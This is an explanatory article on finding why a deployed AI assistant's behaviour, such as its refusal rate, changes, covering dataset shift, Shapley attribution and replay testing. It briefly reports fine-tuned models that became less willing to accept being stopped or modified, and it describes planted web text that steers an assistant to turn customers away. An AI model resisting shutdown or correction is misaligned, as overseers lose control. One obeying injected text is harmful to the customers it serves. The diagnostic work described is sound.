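# Finding the cause when a deployed AI system's behaviour changes

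## Behavioural drift and the causes that can produce it

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how often a deployed AI system does something, beyond ordinary random variation. For example, an assistant may start refusing more requests, calling different tools or writing in a different style. Most such systems run on a large language model, a program that generates text, and many businesses rent the model from a provider and never see its internal workings. Detecting drift mostly means counting how often a behaviour occurs. Attribution, working out which causes produced a change and how much each contributed, is harder because very different causes can change the count in the same way.

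Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on its website, and the assistant's refusal rate (the share of requests it declines) rises from 2.9% to 5.75% within a week. The provider may have put a new version of the model behind the old name, or tightened a safety filter. Someone at the pharmacy may have edited the assistant's instructions. A flu outbreak may have brought in more questions about doses. An outsider may have planted text on a web page the assistant consults in order to turn customers away. The model's latest round of training may have left it with harmful tendencies that nobody intended. Or perhaps nothing changed and the week was a fluke. The right response depends on the cause. The pharmacy should undo a bad edit, but it should probably leave the assistant alone if the flu outbreak is the only cause.

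### The parts of a deployed system

Several things affect the system's answers, and a change in any of them can change the refusal rate. The first is the customers' requests, which the company does not control. The second is the other text the model reads with each request, such as documents, web pages, tool results and memories of earlier conversations. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) traced shifts in the tool calls of agents (models that work through a task by using tools) to stored personal preferences from unrelated contexts, which the models seemed to apply as general instructions.

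The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, keeps its history and runs its tools. It also inserts the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent tests the harness and the model together. A worse result therefore does not by itself show that the model is the cause.

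Safety filters are separate programs that can stop a request or an answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal for Claude models. A classifier can cut off an answer while it is still arriving, an input check can reject the request with an error code, or the model can decline in ordinary prose. A single count of all three cannot show whether the model changed. A monitor that checks only for errors will miss the classifier's refusals because they arrive as successful responses. Operators can also have the system retry a refused request on another Claude model, so customers see fewer refusals even though the first model refuses as often as before.

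A router, where there is one, selects the model for each request. Outsiders know little about routing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers and seven companies that host models, and found that no provider's responses disclosed which route a request had taken.

Behind the router, serving software runs the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) on the provider's machines, sometimes at reduced numerical precision to save money. A model with the same name can therefore behave differently on different hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI ran the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format, while Groq ran it at an undisclosed precision. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not.

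The model behind a name can also change over time. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can switch to a different version. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Software that used the alias throughout would have needed no edits but would have ended up calling a quite different model.

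### The observed rate as a sum

Sort the requests into kinds and call a kind x. The overall refusal rate R is then

R = Σₓ P(x) × P(refuse | x)

where P(x) is the share of requests of kind x, and P(refuse | x) is the share of those requests that the system refuses. Either factor can move R. In the pharmacy's case two kinds of request are enough to show it:

| | Share of dose questions | Refusal rate, dose questions | Refusal rate, everything else | Overall rate |
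|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Week two, if the customers changed | 25% | 20% | 1% | 5.75% |
| Week two, if the system changed | 10% | 48.5% | 1% | 5.75% |

The last two rows have the same overall rate but differ in the columns to its left. The pharmacy can see that difference only if it kept its logs and sorted them sensibly. Sorting is a weak point. If "dose questions" covers both children's paracetamol and opioids, a shift towards opioid questions will raise the category's refusal rate and look like a change in the system.

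The factor P(refuse | x) also has parts of its own. For a system with a filter in front of several models it expands to

P(refuse | x) = F(x) + (1 − F(x)) × Σₖ wₖ(x) × Mₖ(x)

Here F(x) is the chance that the filter stops the request, wₖ(x) is the chance that the router sends a request that passes the filter to model k, and Mₖ(x) is the chance that model k declines it, given the model's prompt and any other input. If the router starts sending more dose questions to the stricter of two models, R rises even though neither model has changed.

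### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Machine learning researchers had too many names for such changes long before chatbots. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected the competing terms in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and proposed one set of definitions. They consider a classifier, a program that learns from one dataset to assign a class y to a case with features x and then has to work on another dataset. The definitions depend on whether x causes y or y causes x. In card fraud, they argue, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so x causes y. In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so y causes x.

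- Covariate shift: x causes y, P(x) changes, and P(y | x) stays the same.
- Prior probability shift, or label shift: y causes x, P(y) changes, and P(x | y) stays the same. An epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms.
- Concept shift: the link itself changes. Where x causes y, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Where y causes x, P(x | y) changes while P(y) stays the same.

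Requests cause responses, so the flu outbreak, which changes what the pharmacy's customers ask, is a covariate shift, and a tightened filter, which changes how the assistant responds to the same request, is a concept shift. Prior shift applies to the customers' intentions, which cause their requests. If more customers want to misuse medicines, but people with that intention phrase their questions as before, the prior distribution of intent has shifted and the assistant receives a different mix of requests. The pharmacy cannot determine the new share of ill-intentioned customers from the text alone. Tasche (2023) explains that many joint distributions of classes and features fit the same observed features perfectly, and only further assumptions, often causal ones, can narrow them down.

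The borrowed terms fit language models badly in a few ways. For a fraud classifier, y is a fact about the world, so concept shift means that the world changed while the classifier stayed the same. But an assistant's y is the system's own output, so concept shift means that the system changed. The term is also very coarse, because P(refuse | x) depends on prompts, filters, tools and weights. A one-line edit to the system prompt and a full retraining therefore both count as concept shift. And some causes change category depending on whether x is defined as the words the customer typed or everything the model read.

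Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention cases in which both factors change at once, but set them aside as rare and, at the time, too hard to solve. Such cases are not unusual in a deployed assistant. A company that launches a new feature may rewrite the prompt and attract new customers on the same day. Part of the resulting change in R is then due to both factors jointly, and an investigator needs a rule for dividing it between them, such as the Shapley value.

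### Three layers, four suspects

Abraham and Bucknall divide the changes that happen after a model's release by where in the system they occur:

- Model layer: new weights from further training, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision).
- System layer: system prompts, classifiers, retrieval of documents, access to tools, routing, the amount of computing a model may spend on an answer, and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens.
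- Surface layer: differences between a provider's chatbot and the service it sells to developers, and the substitution of one model for another in mid-conversation.

A change at any layer is a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and the provider does not disclose it, so a change to a filter can qualify even when the weights stay the same. This scheme is more specific than "concept shift" because it splits the system's response into layers that an investigator could check. It has no layer for the users, though, so the investigator needs both schemes.

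The four main suspects in this kind of investigation fall out as follows.

| Suspect | Type of shift | Layer | How refusals could rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider update | Concept | Any of the three | A stricter model or filter |
| Changed inputs | Covariate | None | More requests of a kind the system already refused |
| Injected goal | Covariate if x is everything the model reads, concept if x is only the user's words | None if the text sits on an outside page, system if someone put it in the system prompt | Planted text tells the model to decline |
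| Emergent misalignment | Concept | Model | The model resists legitimate instructions |

The injected goal is hard to classify in both schemes because an adversary can introduce any kind of shift, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues observed when writing about spam filters and network intrusion.

Emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, is the least natural explanation for a rise in refusals. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice. The unmodified model refused 87% of clearly harmful requests. After training on correct advice it refused 79%, a drop within the noise, and after training on subtly harmful advice it refused 62%. So harmful training lowered refusals of clearly harmful requests. But with step-by-step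 reasoning switched off, the harmfully trained model was 17 percentage points less likely than the correctly trained one to accept being stopped or modified without conditions. Such a model complies more with harmful requests but less with legitimate oversight, so whether its refusal rate rises or falls depends on how many of each it receives. Emergent misalignment therefore deserves more weight as an explanation for an agent whose operators interrupt it often than for a pharmacy's AI assistant, which customers rarely try to shut down.

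### Detecting, locating and explaining a change

Monitoring for machine-learning systems usually raises an alarm when a distribution shifts. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is not enough, because the alarm shows that something changed but not why. The paper says an investigator should ask which subsystem the shift came from (and so which team should deal with it), which component inside that subsystem introduced it, and whether a natural change in the outside world explains it instead.

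Leest and colleagues use a diagram of what causes what, in which each variable has a mechanism. For a variable with no causes in the diagram, the mechanism is its distribution, like P(x) in the pharmacy calculation. For any other variable, it is the distribution given its direct causes, like P(refuse | x). Attributing a shift means finding the mechanism that changed. The diagrams are so far a proposal, which Leest and colleagues illustrate with a made-up system for retaining customers. One of the outcomes they list is that the investigator cannot determine whether the cause lies inside or outside the system.

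Finding where a change occurred is also different from finding its root cause, as one of Kaplan's results shows. A version of Qwen trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved just like the version trained on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often on questions about self-interest. If an operator switched reasoning off to save money, behaviour would change that day, and a competent search would find the reasoning setting, which belongs to the system layer. Switching it back on would remove the symptom, but the tendency would remain because it came from the training data.

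How far an investigator can trace a cause depends on their access to the model. *DriftGuard* (2026) distinguishes methods that intervene on a model's internal activity from methods that alter its inputs and trace failures to particular outside material. The pharmacy rents its model, so it can use only the second kind, for example by removing one document and sending the request again.

### How much a rate moves by itself

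Looking for the cause of a change in behaviour is only worthwhile after ruling out chance. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the system always takes the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but in practice they often do not.

Rounding can make a model give different answers to the same prompt. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, 0.1 plus 10²⁰ minus 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the machine adds from left to right, and to 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. Serving software processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that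 batch size changes the order of addition, and with it the last digits of the scores the model gives candidate tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this small difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, after which the texts diverge.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout, but in a separate speed test that software took 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a batch of requests.

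Refusals can also vary between runs of the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, the verdict (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts. Even at temperature 0 it changed for 5 to 12%, although some of those changes came from the model that labelled the responses. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. A user's report that the assistant answered a question yesterday but refuses it today is therefore very weak evidence that the system has changed.

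Rates vary less by chance when they cover more requests. If the pharmacy handles 10,000 requests a week, its rise of 2.85 points is about ten times the standard error of the difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation. At 200 requests a week, the same rise is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. Both figures assume that requests are independent. If one customer sends the same refused question ten times, those requests are not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger.

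Measuring the noise is better than assuming it. Kaplan ran every model twice on the same 180 questions about self-interest, changing nothing between runs, and the two results typically differed by about 3 points. Results for the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The test of harmful requests had only 35 questions, so it could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. For most comparisons, Kaplan ran the original and altered models side by side on one server. A customer of a hosted model can do the same only while the provider keeps the old snapshot available.

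## Causal methods for dividing a change among its causes

Causal change attribution starts by working out what a rate would have been if only some of the mechanisms behind it had changed.

Suppose sensitive requests rise from 10% to 20% of an assistant's traffic between one month and the next. The share of sensitive requests it refuses rises from 30% to 40%, while it keeps refusing 1% of everything else. The total refusal rate rises 4.9 percentage points, from 3.9% to 8.8%. Combining either month's traffic mix with either month's refusal rates gives four possible total rates.

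| | Old behaviour (refuses 30% of sensitive requests) | New behaviour (refuses 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old inputs (10% sensitive) | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| New inputs (20% sensitive) | 6.8% | 8.8% |

The logs contain only the 3.9% and 8.8% rates. The other two are counterfactual, describing months that never happened. Changing the inputs alone adds 2.9 points to the refusal rate, and changing the behaviour alone adds 1.0. The remaining 1.0 point of the increase is the interaction, which arises because the additional sensitive requests (10% of traffic) were also refused at a rate 10 points higher, and 10% of 10 points is 1 point.

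### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Each player's share is the amount the total rises when that player joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. Here the players are the change in inputs and the change in behaviour. If the inputs change first, they add 2.9 points and the behaviour then adds 2.0. If the behaviour changes first, it adds 1.0 and the inputs then add 3.9. The averages are 3.4 points for the inputs and 1.5 for the behaviour, which sum to 4.9.

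Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, two players who always make the same difference get the same share, and when two games are added together, each player's shares add up as well. These conditions are reasonable for a fair division, but the resulting shares do not predict what would happen if a change were undone. If an operator undid the system change today, refusals would fall from 8.8% to 6.8%, a drop of 2.0 points rather than the 1.5 points in its Shapley share. The 2.0 figure is the relevant one for deciding on a rollback.

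Contributions can also have opposite signs. *Explaining the "Why* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service with two data centres. At 10:00 the first centre handled 40 of its 50 requests successfully and the second 10 of its 20. A minute later the figures were 45 of 50 and 55 of 100. Both centres had improved, but the overall success rate had fallen from 71.4% to 66.7% because a much larger share of the traffic now went to the weaker centre. Shapley's rule applied to those counts gives −12.4 points for the traffic mix and +7.6 for the centres' own performance. An engineer who looked only at the total would see a modest fall and miss the two larger changes behind it.

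### From two causes to many

A deployed assistant has more than two parts that can change. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, extend the calculation to any number. They start from a diagram of what causes what, known as a causal graph, whose arrows never form a loop. The graph splits the joint distribution of all the variables into one mechanism for each:

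P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Πⱼ P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ)

where PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of Xⱼ. In the refusal example this is just P(type) × P(refusal | type). The method then has four steps:

1. Estimate every mechanism from the old data, and again from the new data.
2. Pick a set T of mechanisms and swap in their new versions, leaving the rest old. The product describes a hybrid system.
3. Add up over all the other variables to get the hybrid's refusal rate, and subtract the old rate to get v(T).
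4. For each mechanism j, average the difference it makes over every set T that does not contain it:

φⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of T come before j. With two mechanisms, the formula gives the 3.4 and 1.5 above. With three mechanisms, such as a request type, a filter and a model, there are six orders and eight hybrids. Ten mechanisms give 1,024 hybrids, and with more than ten, investigators usually approximate the formula.

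Here too, chance makes two samples from an unchanged system give slightly different estimates of every mechanism, so each mechanism gets a score that is not quite zero. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether a mechanism changed. They label each record with its period and check whether the label still helps to predict the variable once its direct causes are known. For the assistant, they would check whether refusals differ between months among requests of the same type. If they find no change, the mechanism gets a contribution of zero, and the two samples can be combined to estimate it.

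In simulations, a few independent variables fed into a target, and some of them were shifted by known amounts of 1 to 5 units. With 500 observations per period and a linear regression, the errors in the estimated contributions summed to 0.29 on average. The estimates were accurate, but the causal graph was known and the true relationships were linear. A more flexible learning method did worse, and its errors grew with the size of the shift.

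The example with real data compares men with women instead of one period with another. It uses 30,718 records from a 1994 American census dataset and a graph in which education affects occupation and both affect income. The method attributed nearly all of the difference in the share earning over $50,000 to differences in occupation between men and women with the same education. Nobody knows the correct answer for such data, so the example shows only that the method gives a plausible one.

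In biology, researchers can test an attribution method by disabling a gene and checking whether the method identifies it. In *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions*, Song, Mueller and Manatakis (2026) compared 5,039 unaltered melanoma cells with cells in which one gene had been knocked out. In all three knockouts, the disabled gene ranked first among 36 candidates. They also simulated networks of 100 variables and altered one, five or ten of them. Their method found between 95% and 100% of the altered variables, while picking the variables that had moved most found 60%, 40% and 24% respectively. This simpler approach does badly because a change in one variable moves everything downstream of it. Operators use the same approach when they rank dashboards by how much each has moved. The comparison does not isolate the attribution step, since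 the method also searches for the best set of interventions, but the gap is large.

### Estimating a rate that nobody observed

With two request types, the investigator can calculate the counterfactual rates with simple arithmetic. But real requests differ in many ways, such as language, length and topic, and most combinations are too rare to give a reliable rate. The investigator then has to estimate what the old system would have done with the new requests, and there are two basic ways to do this.

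One method is regression, which uses the old logs to estimate how likely the system was to refuse each type of request, then averages those estimates over the new requests. In the example this gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%. The other is reweighting, which keeps the old responses but weights each one so that the old requests resemble the new ones. Sensitive requests have risen from 10% to 20% of traffic, so each old one counts twice. The rest have fallen from 90% to 80%, so each counts 0.89 times. The weighted refusal rate is again 6.8%.

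In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) use reweighting to explain why a model's performance changes when it moves to a new setting. They get the weights by training a classifier to predict whether a record comes from the old data or the new. If the datasets are the same size and the classifier gives two-to-one odds that a record is from the new data, that record's weight is 2.

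They also argue that the size of a shift is a poor guide to its effect. In the refusal example, Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is 0.044 for the change in request types and 0.0045 for the change in behaviour. By that measure the inputs account for 91% of the change, but their Shapley share of the rise in refusals is only 69%. Budhathoki and colleagues use this divergence for changes in the whole joint distribution, where it conveniently adds up without averaging over orders. Someone who wants to explain a change in the refusal rate should divide that change among its causes, rather than the divergence.

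Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They removed many older patients from the training data to create one known shift, trained the model on hospitals in the American Midwest, and applied it to hospitals in the South. The model's Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. Using only 250 patients from the South, the method attributed 0.0108 of this rise, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older patients to the training data, performance in the South improved by 10.8% and the gap between regions shrank by 36.6%. The finding therefore helped improve the model, though the true share due to age is unknown. In another test, on tissue images from five hospitals, most of the loss of accuracy came from differences in the images and little from differences in how the images related to the diagnosis.

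In these tests the model stays fixed and the data change. When an assistant's own behaviour may have changed, investigators can still use the reweighting, treating P(refusal | type) as one of the mechanisms.

#### Using both estimates at once

Regression fails if the predicted refusal rates are wrong, and reweighting fails if the weights are wrong. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine them so that an error in one does no harm if the other is right. For the case with two mechanisms, the formula is

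estimate = average of g(x) over new requests + average of a(x) × (y − g(x)) over old requests

Here g(x) is the predicted chance of a refusal, a(x) is the weight, and y is 1 if the old system refused and 0 otherwise. The second term uses the regression's errors on old data to correct its predictions for new data.

Suppose the regression wrongly puts the old refusal rate for sensitive requests at 25% instead of 30%. Regression alone then gives an estimate of 5.8%, which is one percentage point too low. Sensitive requests are 10% of the old traffic and have a weight of 2, and the regression is 5 points too low on them, so the second term adds 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1 point and brings the estimate back to 6.8%. If the regression is right, its average error is zero, so wrong weights don't affect the estimate. But if both are wrong, with the regression at 25% and the weight at 1.5 instead of 2, the estimate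 is 6.55%, which is still too low.

With more variables, the estimator needs a regression and a set of weights for each explanatory variable, and at least one of the two must be right for each variable. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and deliberately left out part of the regression or part of the weighting model. The combined estimator did as well as whichever single method was still correct. The estimator provides standard errors, and the Python library DoWhy implements it.

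They then returned to the pay gap, using the 2015 Current Population Survey and the same graph as Budhathoki and colleagues. Among 18,137 men and 14,382 women, women earned $7.91 an hour less. Women's education narrowed the gap, their occupations widened it by slightly more, and most of it remained among people with the same education and occupation. The earlier study had attributed nearly all of its gap to occupation. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since one concerns hourly pay in 2015 and the other a $50,000 threshold in 1994, but they show that a conclusion from one dataset or outcome may not hold for another.

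#### Which inputs, and which part of the behaviour

Knowing that the inputs changed is not very useful without knowing which ones. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) first divides a performance change among the baseline variables (such as age and sex), the other inputs given those, and the outcome given all the inputs. It then scores the individual variables within the last two parts. A variable scores highly if a shift in it alone would reproduce the pattern of gains and losses across different groups of cases.

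The first case is a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for those with heart failure, with 3,750 observations in each group. Most of the drop came from differences in the inputs. Comparing averages was little help because nearly every variable differed significantly. The detailed scores identified two diagnoses: drug-related conditions, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this credible because over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

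The second case is a model that predicts who has public health insurance. It was 84% accurate in Nebraska and 66% accurate in Louisiana. The main cause of the drop was a different relationship between the inputs and the outcome, and annual income contributed most to that difference. The method gave opposite diagnoses in the two cases, although the drops were about the same size (17 and 18 points).

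The approach doesn't need a complete causal graph and gives confidence intervals, which makes it attractive for an assistant whose requests have dozens of attributes. It still assumes a broad causal order from baseline variables to other inputs to outcomes. The detailed scores also depend on a guess about what a shift in only one variable would look like. They measure how much of a pattern a variable explains, not how many percentage points it moved the refusal rate.

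### Should every order count?

At the first level, the hierarchical method changes the inputs first and the outcome mechanism last, rather than averaging over orders. In the refusal example, this attributes 2.9 points to inputs and 2.0 to behaviour. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, argue for such an order wherever the causal graph fixes one. Their argument carries some weight because Janzing and a co-author, Patrick Blöbaum, also helped to develop the 2021 method.

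Their example is an online shop whose revenue is units sold times average price. Price affects how many units customers buy. Shapley's rule averages over both orders of change, but they consider it causally impossible for the units mechanism to change before the price does. They instead measure the contribution of units at the new price and credit price with the rest of the change, including its indirect effect through sales. In simulations with 100 observations per period, both approaches came close to the truth when only price changed, but their fixed order was closer when price and units both changed.

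That last result is weaker than it sounds. The true contribution in those simulations is defined as the contribution under the fixed order, so they show that the estimator recovers this quantity but not that it is the right quantity to estimate. The case for a single order is also less clear for a deployed assistant. Requests cause responses, but a provider can update its model before or after the customers change. If the update came first, the contributions in the order the changes happened were 1.0 for behaviour and 3.9 for inputs.

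The practical complaints are stronger. With about 30 daily observations per period, the 2021 method gave unreliable results even when the graph was correct. An operator who has only daily refusal totals for last month and this month would therefore get unstable Shapley estimates, and logs of individual requests are much better. The 2021 method also took minutes on a system of 34 variables. The new approach ran in 1.6 seconds in a live application, about 400 times faster than the older method in a comparable setup.

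### What the methods assume

#### A known graph

Data alone usually cannot determine the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same loss of performance could come from a shift in x that carries through to y, or from a shift in y that carries through to x. The correct attribution differs between the two cases, and telling them apart requires outside knowledge. When they changed only the link from x to y, the correct graph attributed none of the loss to x, while a graph with the arrow reversed attributed some of the loss to each mechanism. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues likewise found that the Shapley method failed in simulations when the graph had wrong or missing arrows.

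In a single exchange with an assistant, the main causal arrow clearly runs from request to response, since the request comes first. Over a longer period the direction is less clear, because customers who are refused may rephrase and try again, and each attempt adds another sensitive request to the logs. A stricter model would then cause part of the change in inputs, but the calculation above would still attribute 3.4 points to the customers, even though the model caused some of them.

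#### No hidden change in the requests

Suppose the system in the refusal example did not change. Like the pharmacy's "dose questions", "sensitive" covers two kinds of request that have the same label in the logs.

| | Share in old month | Share in new month | Refusal rate in both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly sensitive | 7.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Highly sensitive | 2.5% | 10% | 60% |
| Everything else | 90% | 80% | 1% |

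The overall refusal rate again rises from 3.9% to 8.8%. The rate for sensitive requests again rises from 30% to 40%, because highly sensitive requests have grown from a quarter to half of all sensitive requests. An investigator who sees only the label "sensitive" gets the same Shapley values as before and attributes 1.5 points of the rise to the model, when the correct figure is zero. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

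Quintas-Martinez and colleagues assume that no unmeasured variable differs between the two samples and affects both the measured causes and the outcome. Their pay study shows a milder form of the problem. They describe the pay gap among people with the same education and occupation as a residual, which could reflect discrimination, lost years of experience or other things the survey did not record. P(refusal | type) is a residual in the same sense, because it reflects both the system's behaviour and everything about the requests that the categories do not capture.

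#### Overlapping inputs

Every kind of request in the new data must also have some chance of appearing in the old data. If the company starts accepting photographs, the old logs contain none to reweight. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from text. Requests that were rare in the old data cause a milder version of the problem. If a type of request grows from 0.1% to 5% of traffic, each old example counts 50 times, and a handful of odd responses can determine the result.

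#### Logs that record the right things

The causal maps that Leest and colleagues propose are partly a way to make these assumptions explicit. The maps include both the data that flows through a system and "modulators", settings that affect how a component turns inputs into outputs, such as the model version. If the log records which version of the model, prompt and filter handled each request, an update appears in the graph as a change of version. Otherwise it appears as an unexplained change in P(refusal | type), which is easy to confuse with a hidden change in the requests.

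If the attribution scores are spread over several places on the map, Leest and colleagues advise following up on those places in parallel. The scheme needs a record of how each individual decision was made, from raw data to final action, but they acknowledge that existing tools mostly track whole tables or columns. A company that rents its model also cannot log the model's version if the provider does not disclose it.

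### Replay

Replay is an experiment that measures the missing cells of the table instead of estimating them. The investigator samples stored requests from the old month and the new month, then runs both samples through both the old system and the new one. In the original example, the four refusal rates should be near 3.9%, 4.9%, 6.8% and 8.8%. If the real cause is a hidden change in the requests, the old system will also refuse 8.8% of the new requests, and the new system will refuse only 3.9% of the old ones. The highly sensitive requests don't need to be labelled, because the stored text still contains whatever made them sensitive.

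Replay is therefore more trustworthy than any calculation from logs for separating the effect of changed inputs from the effect of the changed system. It also works for the photographs, provided the old system can accept them. To divide the system's share further, the investigator has to build hybrids, such as the old filter with the new model. Each additional component doubles the number of hybrids, as in the Shapley calculation.

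#### How many requests it takes

The usual formula for comparing two rates p₁ and p₂ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of requests in each arm of the comparison. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

| Comparison | Rates | Requests per arm |
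|---|---|---|
| Whole change | 3.9% against 8.8% | about 385 |
| Behaviour alone, new inputs | 6.8% against 8.8% | about 2,800 |
| Behaviour alone, old inputs | 3.9% against 4.9% | about 6,600 |
| Behaviour alone, sensitive requests only | 30% against 40% | about 350 |

Finding the cause can therefore take far more data than noticing the change. With 385 old requests per arm, an investigator would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the behaviour effect, and could easily conclude that the system had not changed. New requests make a better test set than old ones because the two versions differ on more of them.

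Replaying only the sensitive requests requires even fewer runs. About 3,500 old requests will contain 350 sensitive ones, and the investigator has to run only those. But this test cannot reveal a change in how the system handles ordinary requests. If refusals of ordinary requests had gone from 1% to 2%, that alone would have added 0.9 points to the old month's rate, nearly as much as the effect under study. Detecting that change would take about 2,300 ordinary requests per arm. The investigator should probably oversample the sensitive requests but keep a good number of ordinary ones.

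These figures assume separate requests in each arm. Sending the same requests to both versions can greatly reduce the number needed, depending on how consistent the system is. If the new version refuses everything the old one refused plus another 10% of sensitive requests, about 80 requests are enough. If each refusal is instead random and independent, with a 30% chance in one version and 40% in the other, the number stays around 350 even with pairing.

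#### Telling a changed answer from a noisy one

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, suggests comparing versions by the share of test requests whose type of outcome (answer, abstain, escalate or act) changes from one version to the next. This measure is useful for finding the requests that need inspection. It cannot detect a worse answer when both versions answered, so the framework also checks correctness.

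The statistic also needs a baseline. Suppose every sensitive request has a 30% chance of refusal on each run, and every other request a 1% chance. Two runs of the old system would then give different outcomes for about 6.0% of requests. The old and new systems would give different outcomes for about 6.4%, even though the refusal rate for sensitive requests has risen by 10 points. In practice, the same version may be more consistent than this, but it is rarely perfectly consistent. Kaplan points out that in a well-known comparison of GPT models from 2023, the same version gave different outcomes 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. So a replay should include a second run of the old version, and the investigator should compare refusal rates as well as count changed outcomes.

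#### What has to survive from the old month

Replay requires everything the system read, which may include a system prompt, earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool results as well as the customer's message. Privacy rules may limit how long a company can keep this material.

Dividing a change among its causes also requires an old version that still runs. A provider can change the model behind an endpoint (the address and model name that a customer's software calls), so a company may discover the change only after it can no longer run the old version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) advises companies to write down how the model must behave, test each update against those rules and block any update that fails. This works only when the company can decline the update.

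Stored responses can replace part of the experiment. If the company kept the old month's requests and the old system's responses, it can send those requests to the new system and compare the old system's 3.9% with the new system's 4.9%. This attributes 1.0 point of the change to behaviour and the remaining 3.9 to inputs. But the company cannot get the 6.8% figure without running the old system on the new requests, and it needs that figure to calculate the Shapley values or to show that undoing the update would remove 2.0 points.

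#### Agents

A full replay is harder for an agent because its later inputs depend on its earlier actions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a web-navigation agent's chosen action from the list of options at the first step, then reran the agent. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the overlap in wording between their pages had fallen to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tool results stored from the original run are of little use once the agent takes a different path.

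An investigator can instead give both versions the same recorded history up to some step and compare only the next action. This shows whether the new version tends to choose different tools in the same situation. It does not show how small differences build up over a whole task. Measuring that requires repeated runs in an environment the investigator can reset.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the same idea to a single failure, by altering one recorded step and rerunning the agent to see whether the outcome changes. The paper's example is a customer-support agent that wrongly issues a refund. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision made in the previous step, though it appears to be the cause. Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the responsible step is a poor substitute, with a best accuracy of about 14% on the benchmark the paper cites.

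Predicting which part of a prompt produced a behaviour is also hard. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI investigator edited prompts and measured the effect of each edit over 30 responses. Other models tried to predict from the transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Common techniques for inspecting a model's internal activity did not improve their predictions for either of the two models studied. Running the edited prompt is safer than predicting its effect, but by the formula above, 30 responses per version can reliably detect only large differences, about 34 percentage points for behaviour that occurs around half the time.

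## When the users change and the model does not

A refusal rate can triple while the model stays the same. Between November 2023 and March 2024, a free public chatbot offered one fixed snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, known as 1106. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found in the chatbot's published logs, called WildChat, that the snapshot's refusal rate on requests with at least a slight risk of harm rose from 8.4% in the first month to 25.4% in the last. Kireyev attributes the rise to what people were asking.

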